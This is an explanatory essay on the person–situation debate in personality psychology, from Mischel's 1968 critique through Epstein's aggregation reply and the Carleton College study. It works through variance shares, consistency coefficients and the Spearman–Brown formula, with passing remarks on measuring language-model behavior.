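# The person–situation debate, if-then behavioral signatures, and trait definitions based on behavior alone

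## What the debate was about and the quantities it turns on

The person–situation debate in personality psychology is about whether people have lasting traits that show in their behavior, or whether behavior depends so much on circumstances that trait words are misleading. It took its modern form in 1968, when Walter Mischel argued that people's behavior in one situation correlates only weakly with their behavior in another. Some psychologists responded by averaging each person's behavior over many occasions before comparing people. Others, including Mischel, came to look for the trait in each person's stable pattern of reactions to different situations.

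Two children at a summer camp illustrate the disagreement. They were similar in overall verbal aggression, according to Macmillan's textbook figure *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports that one child was far more aggressive than the rest of the camp when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. The other child was most aggressive during friendly approaches and behaved unremarkably after a warning.

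Whether the two children share a trait depends on what a trait is. If "aggressive" means having a high average level of aggression, they do. If it means a way of responding to particular people, their traits are nearly opposite, and a counselor deciding which child to watch at lunch would have good reason to agree. More observation would not settle the matter, because people on both sides accept the same records.

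### Patterns in behavior and causes of behavior

On any account, a trait is a lasting way in which one individual's behavior differs from that of others. Accounts differ on whether the word refers to the difference itself or to something inside the individual that produces it. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, calls these the summary view and the dispositional view. On the summary view, "aggressive" is a label for a record of insults and threats and doesn't explain any of them. On the dispositional view, aggressiveness is a latent tendency that helps cause such behavior when a situation brings it out.

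A behavior-only trait definition is similar to the summary view. It identifies a trait with a pattern in observed behavior and makes no claim about inner causes or self-description. It can still support prediction, though Krahé does not consider prediction part of the summary view's purpose. For example, a child who has answered forty warnings with insults will probably answer the next one the same way, whatever the reason.

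One argument for this restraint is that the causal reading easily becomes circular. If the insults are the only evidence of aggressiveness, aggressiveness cannot also explain them. Watanabe and Sato (1994), in a Japanese article on observation and prediction in the consistency debate, argue that causal accounts of behavior have no logical basis when they rest on traits derived from observation. A behavior-only definition avoids this objection because it isn't meant to explain behavior.

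Defining traits by behavior alone also has drawbacks. Krahé points out that people who rarely meet danger leave no record of bravery, and that people hide jealousy or avarice for fear of what others will think. A psychologist who believes in latent dispositions can call an untested person brave, perhaps wrongly. A psychologist who uses a behavior-only definition can't judge that person's bravery until danger comes, and will score a secretly jealous person as not jealous. Tying each trait claim to a stated list of situations that every individual has met deals with missing opportunities. It doesn't deal with concealment, or separate two children who show the same pattern for different reasons, such as fear in one and a wish for attention in the other.

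People can accept either reply to Mischel's challenge whether or not they define traits by behavior alone. A psychologist can treat a person's average behavior as only an average or as an estimate of an inner "true score". Mischel and Shoda read the stable pattern as the outward expression of a system of expectations, goals and feelings, but a reader can accept their measurements without accepting that explanation.

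Whether to define traits by behavior alone may seem to matter little for adult humans, since researchers can also ask people about themselves and compare the answers with their behavior. Chimpanzees can't provide self-reports. *Testing for personality consistency across naturally occurring behavioral contexts in sanctuary chimpanzees* compared behaviors across four contexts (feeding, affiliation, resting and solitude) and across two periods. Its analysis of personality structure included only behaviors that were consistent across contexts, over time or both. Language models readily fill in personality questionnaires, but they have learned from a great deal of text in which people describe themselves, so their answers may reproduce patterns from that text without matching their behavior elsewhere.

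Human self-reports are also open to doubt. Krahé quotes the psychologist Seymour Epstein's warning that consistency in what people believe about themselves is "a far cry" from consistency in behavior. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) reviews a video-game experiment that shows how far the two can diverge. Strangers in groups of four played a warfare game, each partnering with every other member of the group. In objective scores, the player's general skill accounted for 63% of the variation in performance, and the particular pairing of player and partner accounted for 35%. In the players' own ratings, the player accounted for 23% of the variation and the pairing for 74%.

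### Individuals, situations and occasions

A single table of data helps to compare the competing definitions on equal terms. Each row is an individual and each column is a situation, such as "an adult gives a warning". Each cell holds several scores, one for each time the individual was in that situation. A row can also represent a pair of people. Lakes and Hoyt, in *Using Generalizability Theory to Assess Construct Validity of Psychological Measures*, analyzed observers' ratings of 27 caregiver–child pairs and found that the pairs differed greatly in how they interacted from one situation to the next.

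The standard model breaks every score in the table into five parts:

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + pᵢ + sⱼ + (ps)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

- yᵢⱼₖ is the score of individual i in situation j on occasion k.
- μ is the mean of the whole table.
- pᵢ is the person effect: how far individual i's average lies above or below μ.
- sⱼ is the situation effect: how far the average score in situation j lies above or below μ.
- (ps)ᵢⱼ is the person-by-situation interaction: how far individual i, in situation j, regularly departs from what pᵢ and sⱼ would lead one to expect. The brackets mark a single quantity, not a multiplication.
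- eᵢⱼₖ is the residual: whatever was peculiar to that one occasion, including mistakes in scoring.

Lakey gives a small made-up table of anxiety scores that shows the subtraction at work.

| | Funeral | Speech | First date | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Person 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Mean | 7.3 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

Person 1's anxiety averages about 0.8 above the overall mean of 5.9, and anxiety at funerals averages about 1.4 above it. Together these predict a score of 8.1 for Person 1 at a funeral. The actual score is 9, which is 0.9 higher. Lakey describes Person 1 as highly anxious at funerals but not when giving speeches, which fits the raw scores of 9 and 6. But Person 1's score for speeches is also 0.9 higher than predicted, because speeches cause the other two people so little anxiety. Relative to what is usual in each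 situation, Person 1 is equally over-anxious at funerals and when giving speeches, and unusually calm on first dates.

An if-then signature, or situation-behavior profile, is a stable pattern of this relative kind. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) distinguishes the elevation of a profile from its shape. In the model, pᵢ is the elevation and the row of (ps)ᵢⱼ values is the shape. The two camp children had similar elevations and very different shapes.

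With one score per cell, however, it is impossible to tell whether that 0.9 reflects how Person 1 always responds to funerals or a bad night's sleep, because the interaction and the residual are combined. Brennan, in *Generalizability Theory*, notes the same limit for a design with test-takers, essay prompts and raters, where the residual contains the three-way interaction along with every source of error that the design leaves out. Observing each person in each situation several times separates the two. The part of the combined term that recurs whenever the situation does is interaction, and the rest is residual. The residual, e, may still include real effects on behavior, such as those of a passing mood or a quarrel at breakfast.

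### Three coefficients from the same table

Variance measures how spread out scores are, as the average squared distance from their mean. If the parts of the model are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total, as a Council of Europe text on test analysis explains for persons and test items. P, S, PS and E are the shares of the total variance that come from persons, situations, their interaction and the residual. The constant μ has no variance, so the four shares sum to 1.

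A correlation coefficient, as W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* explains, runs from –1 to +1 and indexes the relationship between two variables. Suppose an observer lists the camp children's aggression after a warning and then their aggression during a friendly approach. The correlation is high if the children who stand well above average on one list also stand well above average on the other, zero if a place on one list gives no hint of the place on the other, and negative if the order tends to reverse. When two lists are equally spread out, the correlation equals the variance they have in common divided by the variance of either list. That rule is enough to derive everything else. (No squaring is needed. The squared correlation answers a separate question, about how well one list predicts the other.)

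Cross-situational consistency is how far individuals keep their rank order from one situation to another. Observing every individual once in situation A and once in situation B gives two lists of scores. Within each list, μ and the situation effect are the same for everyone, so they don't affect rank order. The rest of each score is pᵢ plus an interaction and a residual, both of which differ between A and B. Only pᵢ is common to both lists, so the correlation between them is P/(P + PS + E).

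Temporal stability is the degree to which individuals keep their rank order when the same situation recurs. Both lists now come from situation A. Each individual's pᵢ and interaction are the same in both lists, and only the residual is new, so the correlation rises to (P + PS)/(P + PS + E). Repeatability, which behavioral ecologists use to define animal personality, is the same quantity when every test uses the same situation.

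Profile stability is the correlation between one individual's row of scores in one sample of occasions and the same individual's row in a second sample. The observer first subtracts the usual score for each situation, which removes sⱼ. The person effect is the same in every cell of the row, so differences within the profile come only from the interaction and the residual. The second sample has the same interactions but new residuals, so the expected correlation is approximately PS/(PS + E). It is approximate because a correlation over a handful of situations varies widely between individuals and averages slightly closer to zero than the ratio. Researchers also have to estimate the usual scores from the individuals they observed.

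Published coefficients based on shares of variance do not always separate person effects, situation effects and person-by-situation interaction. In *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models*, the consistency coefficient is the proportion of variance due to person effects, while the "occasion-specificity" coefficient combines situation effects with person-by-situation interaction. A stable if-then signature and a situation that affects everyone alike can therefore count toward the same coefficient. Anyone comparing studies has to check what each coefficient includes, as well as its name.

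The share S appears in none of the three formulas. A fire alarm changes what nearly everyone does, but the most excitable person can remain the most excitable. Krahé distinguishes this consistency of rank order from "absolute" consistency, in which a person would behave at the same level everywhere, and reports that other psychologists consider absolute consistency a straw man that even defenders of traits reject. Mischel similarly complains that readers often took the argument about situations to be the obvious point that people are more aggressive when someone provokes them. He was interested in how the rank order itself changes from one situation to another. These changes are PS in the model.

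### An invented example

Suppose S = .30, P = .15, PS = .25 and E = .30. These figures are invented. In the last column of the table below, S and P stay the same, but the residual includes the whole interaction, so PS = 0 and E = .55.

| Coefficient | Formula | Invented example | Same, with PS moved into E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-situational consistency | P/(P + PS + E) | .15/.70 ≈ .21 | .15/.70 ≈ .21 |
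| Temporal stability | (P + PS)/(P + PS + E) | .40/.70 ≈ .57 | .15/.70 ≈ .21 |
| Expected profile stability | PS/(PS + E) | .25/.55 ≈ .45 | 0 |

The correlation between children's aggressiveness in one situation and in another is .21, and a psychologist who looks only at this figure may well conclude that aggressiveness hardly exists. In the same records, the correlation between children's reactions to a warning one week and the next is .57, which suggests that they are fairly consistent. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different kinds of consistency. Watanabe and Sato suspect that much of the consistency people think they see across situations is really temporal stability. A teacher who sees a child only in the classroom, for example, could easily confuse the two.

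The last column matters more for the debate, I would say, than the contrast between .21 and .57 does.

Cross-situational consistency is .21 in both columns, so a low value doesn't show whether the rest of the variation is a stable pattern or noise. Mischel and Shoda based their test on this point. If only noise remains after the averages are removed, profile stability should average zero, and any reliably positive value is evidence against the view that the rest is noise.

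These values assume that each score comes from one occasion. If the observer averages four occasions in every cell, the residual share falls from .30 to .075, while P and PS don't change. Temporal stability then rises to about .84 and profile stability to about .77, but cross-situational consistency reaches only .32. With more and more occasions, it would approach .15/.40, or about .38, because repeating the same situations never removes the interaction. Two studies can therefore report quite different coefficients for equally consistent people because one team averaged over more occasions.

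The coefficients also depend on which individuals are being compared. Krahé imagines four people, two of whom change dramatically between situations while the other two stay much the same. The rank order changes and the correlation drops, but it would be wrong to call all four inconsistent. Cross-situational consistency and temporal stability are properties of a group, and a group of very similar individuals will have a small P however steadily each one behaves. A comparison of several language models with similar training could have this problem. Profile stability describes one individual, though the group still provides the standard for what is usual.

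The invented variance shares look reasonable next to real ones. Across 22 samples that answered a questionnaire about anxiety in specific situations, Lakey reports that the interaction accounted for 17% of the variance, persons for 8% and situations for 7%. For five broad personality traits among Dutch students, one study found about 20% for the interaction, 20% for persons and 12% for situations. In both cases, the interaction is at least as large as the person effect. But these data are largely self-reports, and where respondents fill in a questionnaire only once, nobody knows how much of the interaction would recur on another day. Calculating the three coefficients from such shares requires repeated observation of behavior, which is much more expensive to collect.

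## The finding of low consistency across situations, 1928 to 1983

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May directed the Character Education Inquiry, a five-year project at Teachers College, Columbia University. Maller, who later reanalyzed its correlations, ranked it among the most extensive research on the measurement of character. According to Krahé, more than 10,000 schoolchildren took part. Hartshorne and May gave them opportunities to cheat, steal and lie, apparently with no risk of being caught, and unobtrusively recorded what they did.

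Hartshorne and May used several tests for each kind of deceit. A child might have the chance to steal money at a party, during a game or in the classroom. If honesty were a general trait, the children who stole at the party should also have been the most likely to steal in class and to lie. In the results they published in 1928, correlations between the measures across the whole sample ranged from –.003 to .312. They concluded that a child's honesty depends mainly on the specific situation, and that psychologists should look for the features of situations that encourage or discourage deceit.

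A year later Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys at a summer camp. To study extraversion and introversion, he collected daily records of how each boy behaved in 21 situations, including how much of the time he talked at the table and how much he worked or played alone. The average correlation across situations was about .14, and the most common value was zero. Mischel writes that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave the study of personality for social psychology.

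Both studies changed the behavior along with the situation. Talking at table and playing alone are different acts in different settings, and so are stealing at a party and lying to a teacher. Krahé reports the philosopher William Alston's distinction between different expressions of a trait and similar acts in different situations. A dominant person may always interrupt and never give orders, so a low correlation between different expressions is little evidence about consistency, whereas one between similar acts in different situations does count against it. Hartshorne and May's range covers both kinds of comparison and doesn't by itself show how much of the weakness comes from each.

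The way these psychologists divided up situations may also have lowered the correlations. Mischel and Shoda point out that early researchers defined situations by place and activity, such as a dining hall or an arithmetic test. A boy may be teased, praised and bored during one lunch. If he reacts differently to each, his score for "lunch" depends on what happened to him and will poorly predict how he behaves at woodwork.

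### Allport's reply

In 1937 Gordon Allport, the leading trait theorist of the time, objected that Hartshorne and May had decided for themselves which acts belonged together. They treated lying and stealing as two signs of dishonesty, but the children may not have seen them that way. Krahé gives the example of a child who lies because she is afraid of punishment but, having plenty of pocket money, never steals. She would lower the correlation between lying and stealing without being erratic. One could call her fearful, and her fear might also lead her to hide or be excessively polite.

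Daryl Bem later generalized this point, arguing that an investigator who finds inconsistency has found a disagreement with the participants about which acts and situations are equivalent.

Allport also objected that a correlation across thousands of children does not show how consistent any one child is. He wanted psychologists to study individuals one at a time and work out which situations were equivalent for each person. Most researchers kept comparing groups for several decades.

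His first objection is a good one, but if trait theorists can decide which acts express a child's trait after seeing the records, no record could show that the child lacks the trait. They need some other basis for grouping the acts, such as an earlier set of observations. Krahé's version of the argument includes a safeguard of this kind, because it requires the child's pattern of lying and not stealing to be stable over time. This requirement also fits a trait definition based on behavior alone, since records of behavior can show whether the pattern recurs.

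### Mischel's argument in 1968

By the time Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, many more studies had found correlations like Newcomb's. The book begins by distinguishing the summary sense of "trait" from the inner cause that Allport meant by it. It then adds a third sense: a construct that psychologists invent to help explain differences in behavior, without claiming that it exists inside anyone.

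Mischel mainly challenged the assumption, common among trait theorists, that inner traits have "fairly generalized effects on behavior". On this model, the more submissive acts a person performs, the stronger the underlying submissiveness, and a strong trait should appear in many kinds of situation. Psychoanalytic theorists read behavior less directly, and might take submissiveness as a sign of hidden aggression, but they too assumed a core that stays much the same whatever the situation. Both groups therefore needed evidence that some order among individuals persists when the situation changes.

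Mischel reviewed research on a wide range of personality characteristics and found very little evidence of consistency across situations outside certain areas of intellectual functioning. He also looked at how well questionnaires predict behavior. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, quotes the passage in which Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers repeatedly found between questionnaire scores and almost anything measured by other means. Correlations between questionnaires were often much higher, and Mischel complained that personality research relied overwhelmingly on questionnaires.

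People still seem consistent to those who know them, and Mischel explained this partly by arguing that the consistency lies in the observer. His book describes a boy whose mother brings him to a clinic because he is demanding and stubborn. A Freudian might see low ego strength, and a follower of Alfred Adler might see an inferiority complex, while a behaviorist would ask what in the boy's present life keeps the behavior going. Mischel wrote that investigators' expectations affect what they find as well as what they look for. Richard Shweder and other psychologists developed this into the view that observers use trait words as categories to organize what they see, and that these categories make behavior look more orderly than it is.

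Ratings by acquaintances are some of the best evidence for traits. Krahé reports that studies using ratings by peers, teachers and clinicians find convincing consistency, whereas objective tests of behavior give erratic results. If observers supply the consistency themselves, the ratings lose much of their value. But several studies have found significant correlations between people's ratings of themselves and other people's ratings of them. A shared vocabulary might lead two raters to assume that hostile people are also stubborn, but it can't explain why both rate Anna as more hostile than Ben. They must have noticed something about Anna, even if it is only how she behaves in the one setting where both of them see her.

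Finally, Mischel asked what a trait construct adds to the "analysis, prediction, and modification of behavior". A clinician who explains a boy's tantrums by a trait inferred from them is reasoning in a circle and still doesn't know when the next tantrum will come or how to prevent it. Mischel thought that research on the conditions that produce and maintain behavior would help more. A year later, Allan Wicker made a similar challenge to research on attitudes, arguing that people's attitudes were poor predictors of what they did.

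Krahé notes that nobody in the debate seriously disputed stability over time. Studies of self-ratings and observers' ratings have found correlations of about .70 or more over intervals of up to thirty years. A behavioral measure of how readily people respond to hypnotic suggestions had a correlation of .71 over twenty-five years. Mischel's evidence of low consistency across situations is compatible with traits in the summary sense, so long as each trait's label names the situations it covers.

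### Situationism

Many readers nevertheless took the book as an attempt to abolish personality. In 2004 Mischel described the "person versus situation" debate that followed as a series of futile battles over which of the two explained more variance. In his view, people on both sides assumed that the more situations mattered as causes of behavior, the less persons did. He had meant that psychologists should study the two together. The book itself (Mischel, 1968) did not leave out the individual, since it was concerned with the meaning that stimuli acquire for each person.

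The stronger position is called situationism. Krahé uses the term for views ranging from B. F. Skinner's radical behaviorism to social learning theories such as Albert Bandura's. Situationists hold that behavior is specific to situations, that the stimuli in a situation cause the responses observed there, and that experiments are the best way to discover these links. They also attribute differences between individuals in the same situation mainly to measurement error. They favored evidence like that from a well-known experiment by Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage, in which participants gave someone who had frustrated them more electric shocks when a gun was in the room than when a badminton racket was.

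The claim about measurement error goes furthest beyond Mischel's evidence and is the easiest to test. If differences within a situation were only error, they would disappear when the situation recurred, and temporal stability would be near zero. The hypnosis result contradicts that prediction for at least one kind of behavior. Social learning theorists had already softened the claim by allowing for differences in people's skills, attention and expectations. Cross-situational consistency isn't zero either. Mischel and Shoda describe the typical coefficients as "low but nonzero" and say psychologists now widely accept this.

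Kenneth Bowers criticized the methods behind situationism in 1973. Experimenters assign people to conditions at random so that personal differences cancel out, then look for differences between conditions. If they find none, they usually blame a weak manipulation rather than conclude that people are consistent. A psychologist who relies only on such experiments will collect plenty of evidence that situations matter and very little about whether personal differences do. Bowers also argued that a link between a stimulus and a response doesn't explain the response. An apple falls when someone lets go of it, but physicists needed a theory of gravitation to explain why.

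Mischel's later accounts tend to place him entirely outside this camp, but his 1968 text gives some support to readers who put him in it. He wrote there that his approach sought "general rules that relate environmental changes to behavior changes", which a situationist could also have written. Still, someone can look for such rules without believing that individual differences are error.

### Two correlations near .30

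Mischel's figure of .20 to .30 is for correlations between a questionnaire and a behavior, whereas Hartshorne and May's correlations, and Newcomb's, are between one behavior and another. Psychologists have often treated the two kinds as the same. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter gives a single ceiling of .30, "or at most .40", for correlations between personality and behavior "or between behavior in one situation and behavior in another". Funder quotes Mischel's definition of the personality coefficient correctly but on the next page describes it as a limit on correlations among measures that are not questionnaires.

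The two correlations can be low for different reasons. A questionnaire may predict behavior badly because behavior is inconsistent, because people don't know themselves, or because they don't want to admit to cheating. Flaws in a questionnaire can't explain a low correlation between two records of behavior, so this second correlation is the one that matters for a trait definition based on behavior alone.

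They are also on different scales. Let C stand for cross-situational consistency, which is the person effect's share of the variance among individuals within a situation. Suppose a questionnaire measured every individual's person effect perfectly. Its correlation with behavior in a single situation would be the square root of C, because a correlation between a score and one of its uncorrelated parts is the square root of that part's share of the variance. If the questionnaire is imperfect, and has no other connection with the behavior, then

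correlation of questionnaire with behavior = a × √C

where a is the correlation between the questionnaire and the person effect.

| Cross-situational consistency (C) | Best possible correlation of a general questionnaire with one behavior (√C) |
|---|---|
| .09 | .30 |
| .14 (Newcomb's average) | .37 |
| .30 | .55 |

At the level of consistency Newcomb found, a questionnaire that correlated .30 with behavior in one situation would reach about four-fifths of the maximum possible correlation. If behavior in one situation correlated .30 with behavior in another, a perfect questionnaire could correlate at most .55 with behavior in either. A correlation of .30 can therefore reflect quite different degrees of consistency, depending on whether the researcher correlated behavior with a questionnaire or with behavior in another situation.

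The limit applies to questionnaires about a person's general level. A questionnaire about how a boy behaves at meals could better predict how much he talks at lunch, because it would also capture how his behavior at meals regularly differs from his own average. Funder grants that prediction improves as the question gets closer to the behavior, but objects that this adds little understanding. For example, saying that Mary is dominant in business meetings because she tends to be dominant in them explains almost nothing.

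### Nine percent of the variance

Critics of traits often squared the correlation of .30 and said that personality explains 9% of the variance in behavior. The arithmetic is correct. When questionnaire scores and behavior scores are each scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best straight-line prediction of a person's behavior is .30 times their questionnaire score. These predictions have a variance of .30², or .09, and the prediction errors account for the remaining .91.

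When every participant takes the same test in the same laboratory, the other 91% of the variance contains whatever the questionnaire failed to measure, each person's particular way of reacting to that laboratory, passing moods and scoring errors. Some people attributed this 91% to the situation, but the situation is the same for all participants and can't account for any of the differences between them.

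Squaring a correlation also makes a modest relationship look negligible. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, count it among the common ways researchers mislead readers about effect sizes. In 1982, Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin proposed turning the correlation into a success rate instead. In a hypothetical group of 200 children, half score high on an aggression questionnaire and half get into a fight during the term. If the correlation between the two classifications is .30, then 65 of the 100 high scorers get into a fight, compared with 35 of the 100 low scorers. A teacher who predicted fights from the questionnaire would be right 65% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from guessing. Funder uses this method when he says that correlations of .30 to .40 allow correct yes-or-no predictions 65 to 70% of the time.

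Those success rates are a little high because they apply to a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If aggression and questionnaire scores both follow a bell curve with a correlation of .30, and the teacher divides each at its midpoint, the predictions are right only about 60% of the time. That accuracy might help a school decide where to put an extra playground supervisor, but it would be a poor basis for expelling a student.

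The correlation between a behavior and any single cause is also limited, because the squared correlations of independent causes with the behavior can't add up to more than 1. Eleven equally important causes could each correlate about .30 with a behavior and together determine it completely. Funder cites an argument of this kind by Stephan Ahadi and Ed Diener, and concludes that correlations in this range are about the maximum to expect for a behavior with many determinants. But nobody knows that behavior has eleven equal causes, so the argument shows only that a correlation of .30 need not be a sign of failure.

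### Funder and Ozer's comparison with experiments

In *Behavior as a Function of the Situation* (1983), David Funder and Daniel Ozer examined what counts as a large effect in psychology. Social psychologists usually reported whether an experimental effect was statistically significant, which depends partly on the number of participants, while personality psychologists reported correlations. It was easy to see that the correlations were small, but few people knew how large the experimental effects were on the same scale.

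Funder and Ozer converted the results of some of the most famous demonstrations of the power of situations. In Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith's experiment, students received either one dollar or twenty for telling someone that a dull task was interesting, and the amount correlated .36 with how far their own attitudes changed. In John Darley's experiments on helping strangers, the correlation with helping was .38 for the number of bystanders and .39 for how much of a hurry the participant was in. Stanley Milgram ordered participants to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. Their obedience correlated .42 with the victim's distance from them and .36 with the experimenter's closeness. (These figures ignore whether each correlation was positive or negative.)

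Two of Milgram's conditions show how a striking experimental result can correspond to an ordinary correlation. When the victim was in another room, 26 of 40 participants went on to the highest shock, compared with 12 of 40 when participants had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. Scoring each condition and each outcome as 0 or 1 gives a correlation of .35. The difference in condition therefore accounts for only about 12% of the variance, though few people would call a fall in obedience from 65% to 30% trivial.

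Funder and Ozer's reply is a good answer to anyone who dismisses traits on the grounds that correlations of .30 or .40 are too small to matter, because by that standard the effect of the victim's distance would also be too small to matter. Richard Nisbett had raised the supposed ceiling for traits to .40 in 1980, so the two sets of figures overlap. Funder supports the same comparison with a later and much broader review of social psychology by Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota.

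The comparison is weaker as a measure of how powerful situations are in general. Funder and Ozer chose a handful of celebrated studies, and the size of each correlation depends on how far apart the experimenters set their conditions. Comparing payments of twenty dollars and one dollar, for example, produces a different correlation from comparing payments of two dollars and one. A correlation based on differences between conditions also cannot measure the effect of what all the conditions have in common. Much of the shock of Milgram's work came from how many ordinary people obeyed at all, and that would have been just as disturbing if the victim's distance had made no difference.

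The comparison also doesn't measure cross-situational consistency. Like the fire alarm, a closer victim could change what everyone does without changing who obeys more than whom. It could also make half the participants stop earlier and the other half later, which might leave the average the same but completely change the order. Milgram couldn't have known whether the order changed, because each participant took part in only one of the conditions compared. The same is true of Darley's participants and of Festinger and Carlsmith's. Researchers have to observe the same people in both situations to find out whether the most obedient people in one are also the most obedient in the other, as Newcomb did with his 51 boys.

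## The reply from averaging behavior over many occasions, 1979 onward

Newcomb observed the same 51 boys in every situation, and the average correlation was only .14. Seymour Epstein responded to results like this by arguing that psychologists had expected too much of single observations. Children's scores on two one-question arithmetic tests might hardly match, because one question is a poor measure of arithmetic skill. In Epstein's view, behavior at one lunch is a poor measure of extraversion for the same reason.

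He didn't deny that single acts mostly depend on the situation. As Krahé summarizes his position, a trait is a broad tendency, so it can predict only a person's average behavior over a sufficient range of times and situations. The remedy is aggregation, or averaging each person's behavior over many occasions or situations before comparing people.

### Epstein's four studies

In 1979 Epstein published four studies that correlated people's behavior on odd-numbered days with their behavior on even-numbered days. He treated each day's behavior like one question on a test. Test designers often check a test in the same way, by correlating people's scores on the odd-numbered questions with their scores on the even-numbered ones.

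In the first study, participants reported their emotions for a month. For six pleasant emotions, such as feeling happy or calm, the average correlation between the first day and the second was .36. It rose to .88 when Epstein correlated the average of all the odd days with the average of all the even days. In the second study, a peer recorded each participant's impulsive and sociable behavior for 14 days. The third study covered 12 days and used more objective measures, from heart rate to borrowing a pencil from the tutor. Correlations rose in the same way in the second and third studies. The fourth study compared 14 days of self-reports and objective measures with standard personality questionnaires. The correlations were substantial once Epstein averaged the behavior over enough days.

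Correlations between single days were erratic as well as low. In the first study, self-punishment on one day correlated –.04 with self-punishment on the next, whereas the tendency to discharge tension correlated .81. A psychologist with just two days of records might have concluded that only the second was a trait. With averages over the month, nearly all the correlations fell between .70 and .90.

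Averaging did not make every participant look steady. Epstein also calculated reliability for each person separately, and for pleasant emotions it ranged from .13 to .95. Krahé points out that the person at .13 was not necessarily erratic, since that person's feelings may have changed systematically.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

Epstein's results follow a rule that psychologists had long used to work out how much more reliable a test becomes when they make it longer. If single measures correlate r with one another on average, then the average of k measures correlates with the average of another k measures of the same kind at

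kr / (1 + (k – 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, and it follows from the model of persons, situations and interactions. Suppose an observer averages each child's behavior over k different situations. The person effect is the same in every situation, so averaging leaves its variance, P, unchanged. The interactions and residuals vary between situations and partly cancel out, so their combined variance falls from PS + E to (PS + E)/k. The correlation between two such averages is therefore P divided by P + (PS + E)/k, which is equivalent to the Spearman–Brown formula.

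In the invented example, where cross-situational consistency was about .21, averages over 10 situations would correlate about .73 with averages over 10 others. The correlation would be about .85 with 20 situations in each set and would reach .90 with 33.

The same formula implies that if Newcomb had averaged each boy's scores over all 21 situations at his camp, these averages would have correlated about .77 with averages from another 21 similar situations. The result that led him to give up studying personality was therefore compatible with quite reliable overall differences between the boys.

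Epstein's own figures also fit the formula. Starting from a correlation of .36 between single days, it predicts .89 for averages of 14 days, and he found .88. Because the higher figure can be predicted so closely from the lower one, it adds little information and gives anyone who considered .36 unimpressive no new reason to change their mind.

Averages can correlate highly even when behavior is barely consistent from one situation to the next. If behavior in one situation correlated only .02 with behavior in another, averages over 100 situations would correlate .67 with averages over another 100. Such a result shows that people differ in their average behavior and that there were enough observations to detect the difference, but not that the difference is large compared with everything else that affects what people do.

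The formula also assumes that both sets of situations are samples from the same population. Ten classroom situations may all involve a teacher, so a child who resents teachers will react similarly in all ten, and averaging won't cancel that reaction out. The child's average will then predict behavior well in ten more classroom situations, but less well at home than the formula implies. Before applying the formula, a researcher has to say which situations the average is supposed to represent. The same applies to anyone who averages a language model's behavior over prompts.

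Epstein averaged behavior over days, and a student's days contain much the same classes, meals and friends. The high correlations between odd and even days might therefore come partly from people repeating their surroundings. Psychologists later tested this by observing people in controlled laboratory sessions. Averages were still highly consistent, so repeated surroundings can't be the whole explanation. But Epstein's comparison of odd and even days measures stability over time, which Mischel had never seriously disputed.

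### The Carleton College study

Walter Mischel and Philip Peake made this objection in 1982, with data from Carleton College in Minnesota. They observed conscientious behavior in 63 students, using 19 measures such as attending class, handing in work on time and keeping a tidy room. They also studied friendliness. Because they recorded the same behaviors repeatedly, they could use the same data to calculate how stable behavior was over time and how consistent it was across situations.

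Mischel and Peake found that the average temporal stability of conscientious behavior was about .29 for single observations and about .65 when they averaged repeated observations of each measure. The average correlation between different measures rose only from about .08 to about .13. A student who came to class on time this month would probably do so next month, but might well have an untidy room. Mischel and Peake concluded that averaging helps establish stability over time but does little for consistency across situations.

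They averaged behavior over repeats of one situation, whereas the Spearman–Brown calculation for the invented example averaged over different situations. The two procedures have very different effects, even with the same people and the same variance shares.

| What the two averages contain | 1 observation in each | 10 in each | 20 in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A, and situation A again | .57 | .93 | .96 |
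| Situation A, and situation B | .21 | .35 | .36 |
| Different situations, and the same number of others | .21 | .73 | .85 |

The middle row soon levels off because repeating a situation removes only the residual. Averaging over different situations also removes people's reactions to particular situations, so only the last row shows a large rise in consistency across situations.

The Carleton figures give a rough estimate of where the middle row would level off for real students. Dividing the consistency of .13 by the stability of .65 corrects for the residual and gives .20. About a fifth of the stable differences among students were therefore common to the different measures of conscientiousness, and the rest were specific to particular measures. This estimate may be too low, because tidying a room and attending a class are different acts as well as different situations. Hartshorne and May's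 study has the same problem.

Epstein replied in 1983 with *The stability of confusion*. He had already argued that single items of behavior are too unreliable and too narrow to measure broad traits, and that behavior is often so situation-specific that researchers need to average across situations, occasions or both. In the abstract of a paper on aggregation, he also warned that the wrong kind of averaging can lose information and even lower reliability. On this view, a correlation between tidy rooms and punctual essays compares two narrow items, however often someone inspects the room.

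The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of .74 for the average of 19 measures that correlate .13 on average, which is respectable for a personality scale. Krahé reports that reanalyses by James Conley and by Sampo Paunonen and Douglas Jackson found substantially more consistency than Mischel and Peake had. The arithmetic supports both Mischel and Peake's claim that one kind of conscientious behavior poorly predicts another and Epstein's claim that a student's general level of conscientiousness can be measured well.

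Krahé also cites Diener and Larsen's *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (1984) in support of aggregation. They studied a wide range of feelings, thoughts and behaviors, and found that the responses most stable over time were also the most consistent across situations. This supports Epstein less than it may seem, because a large person effect tends to raise both the stability and consistency coefficients, and stable reactions to particular situations can still be as large as the person effect.

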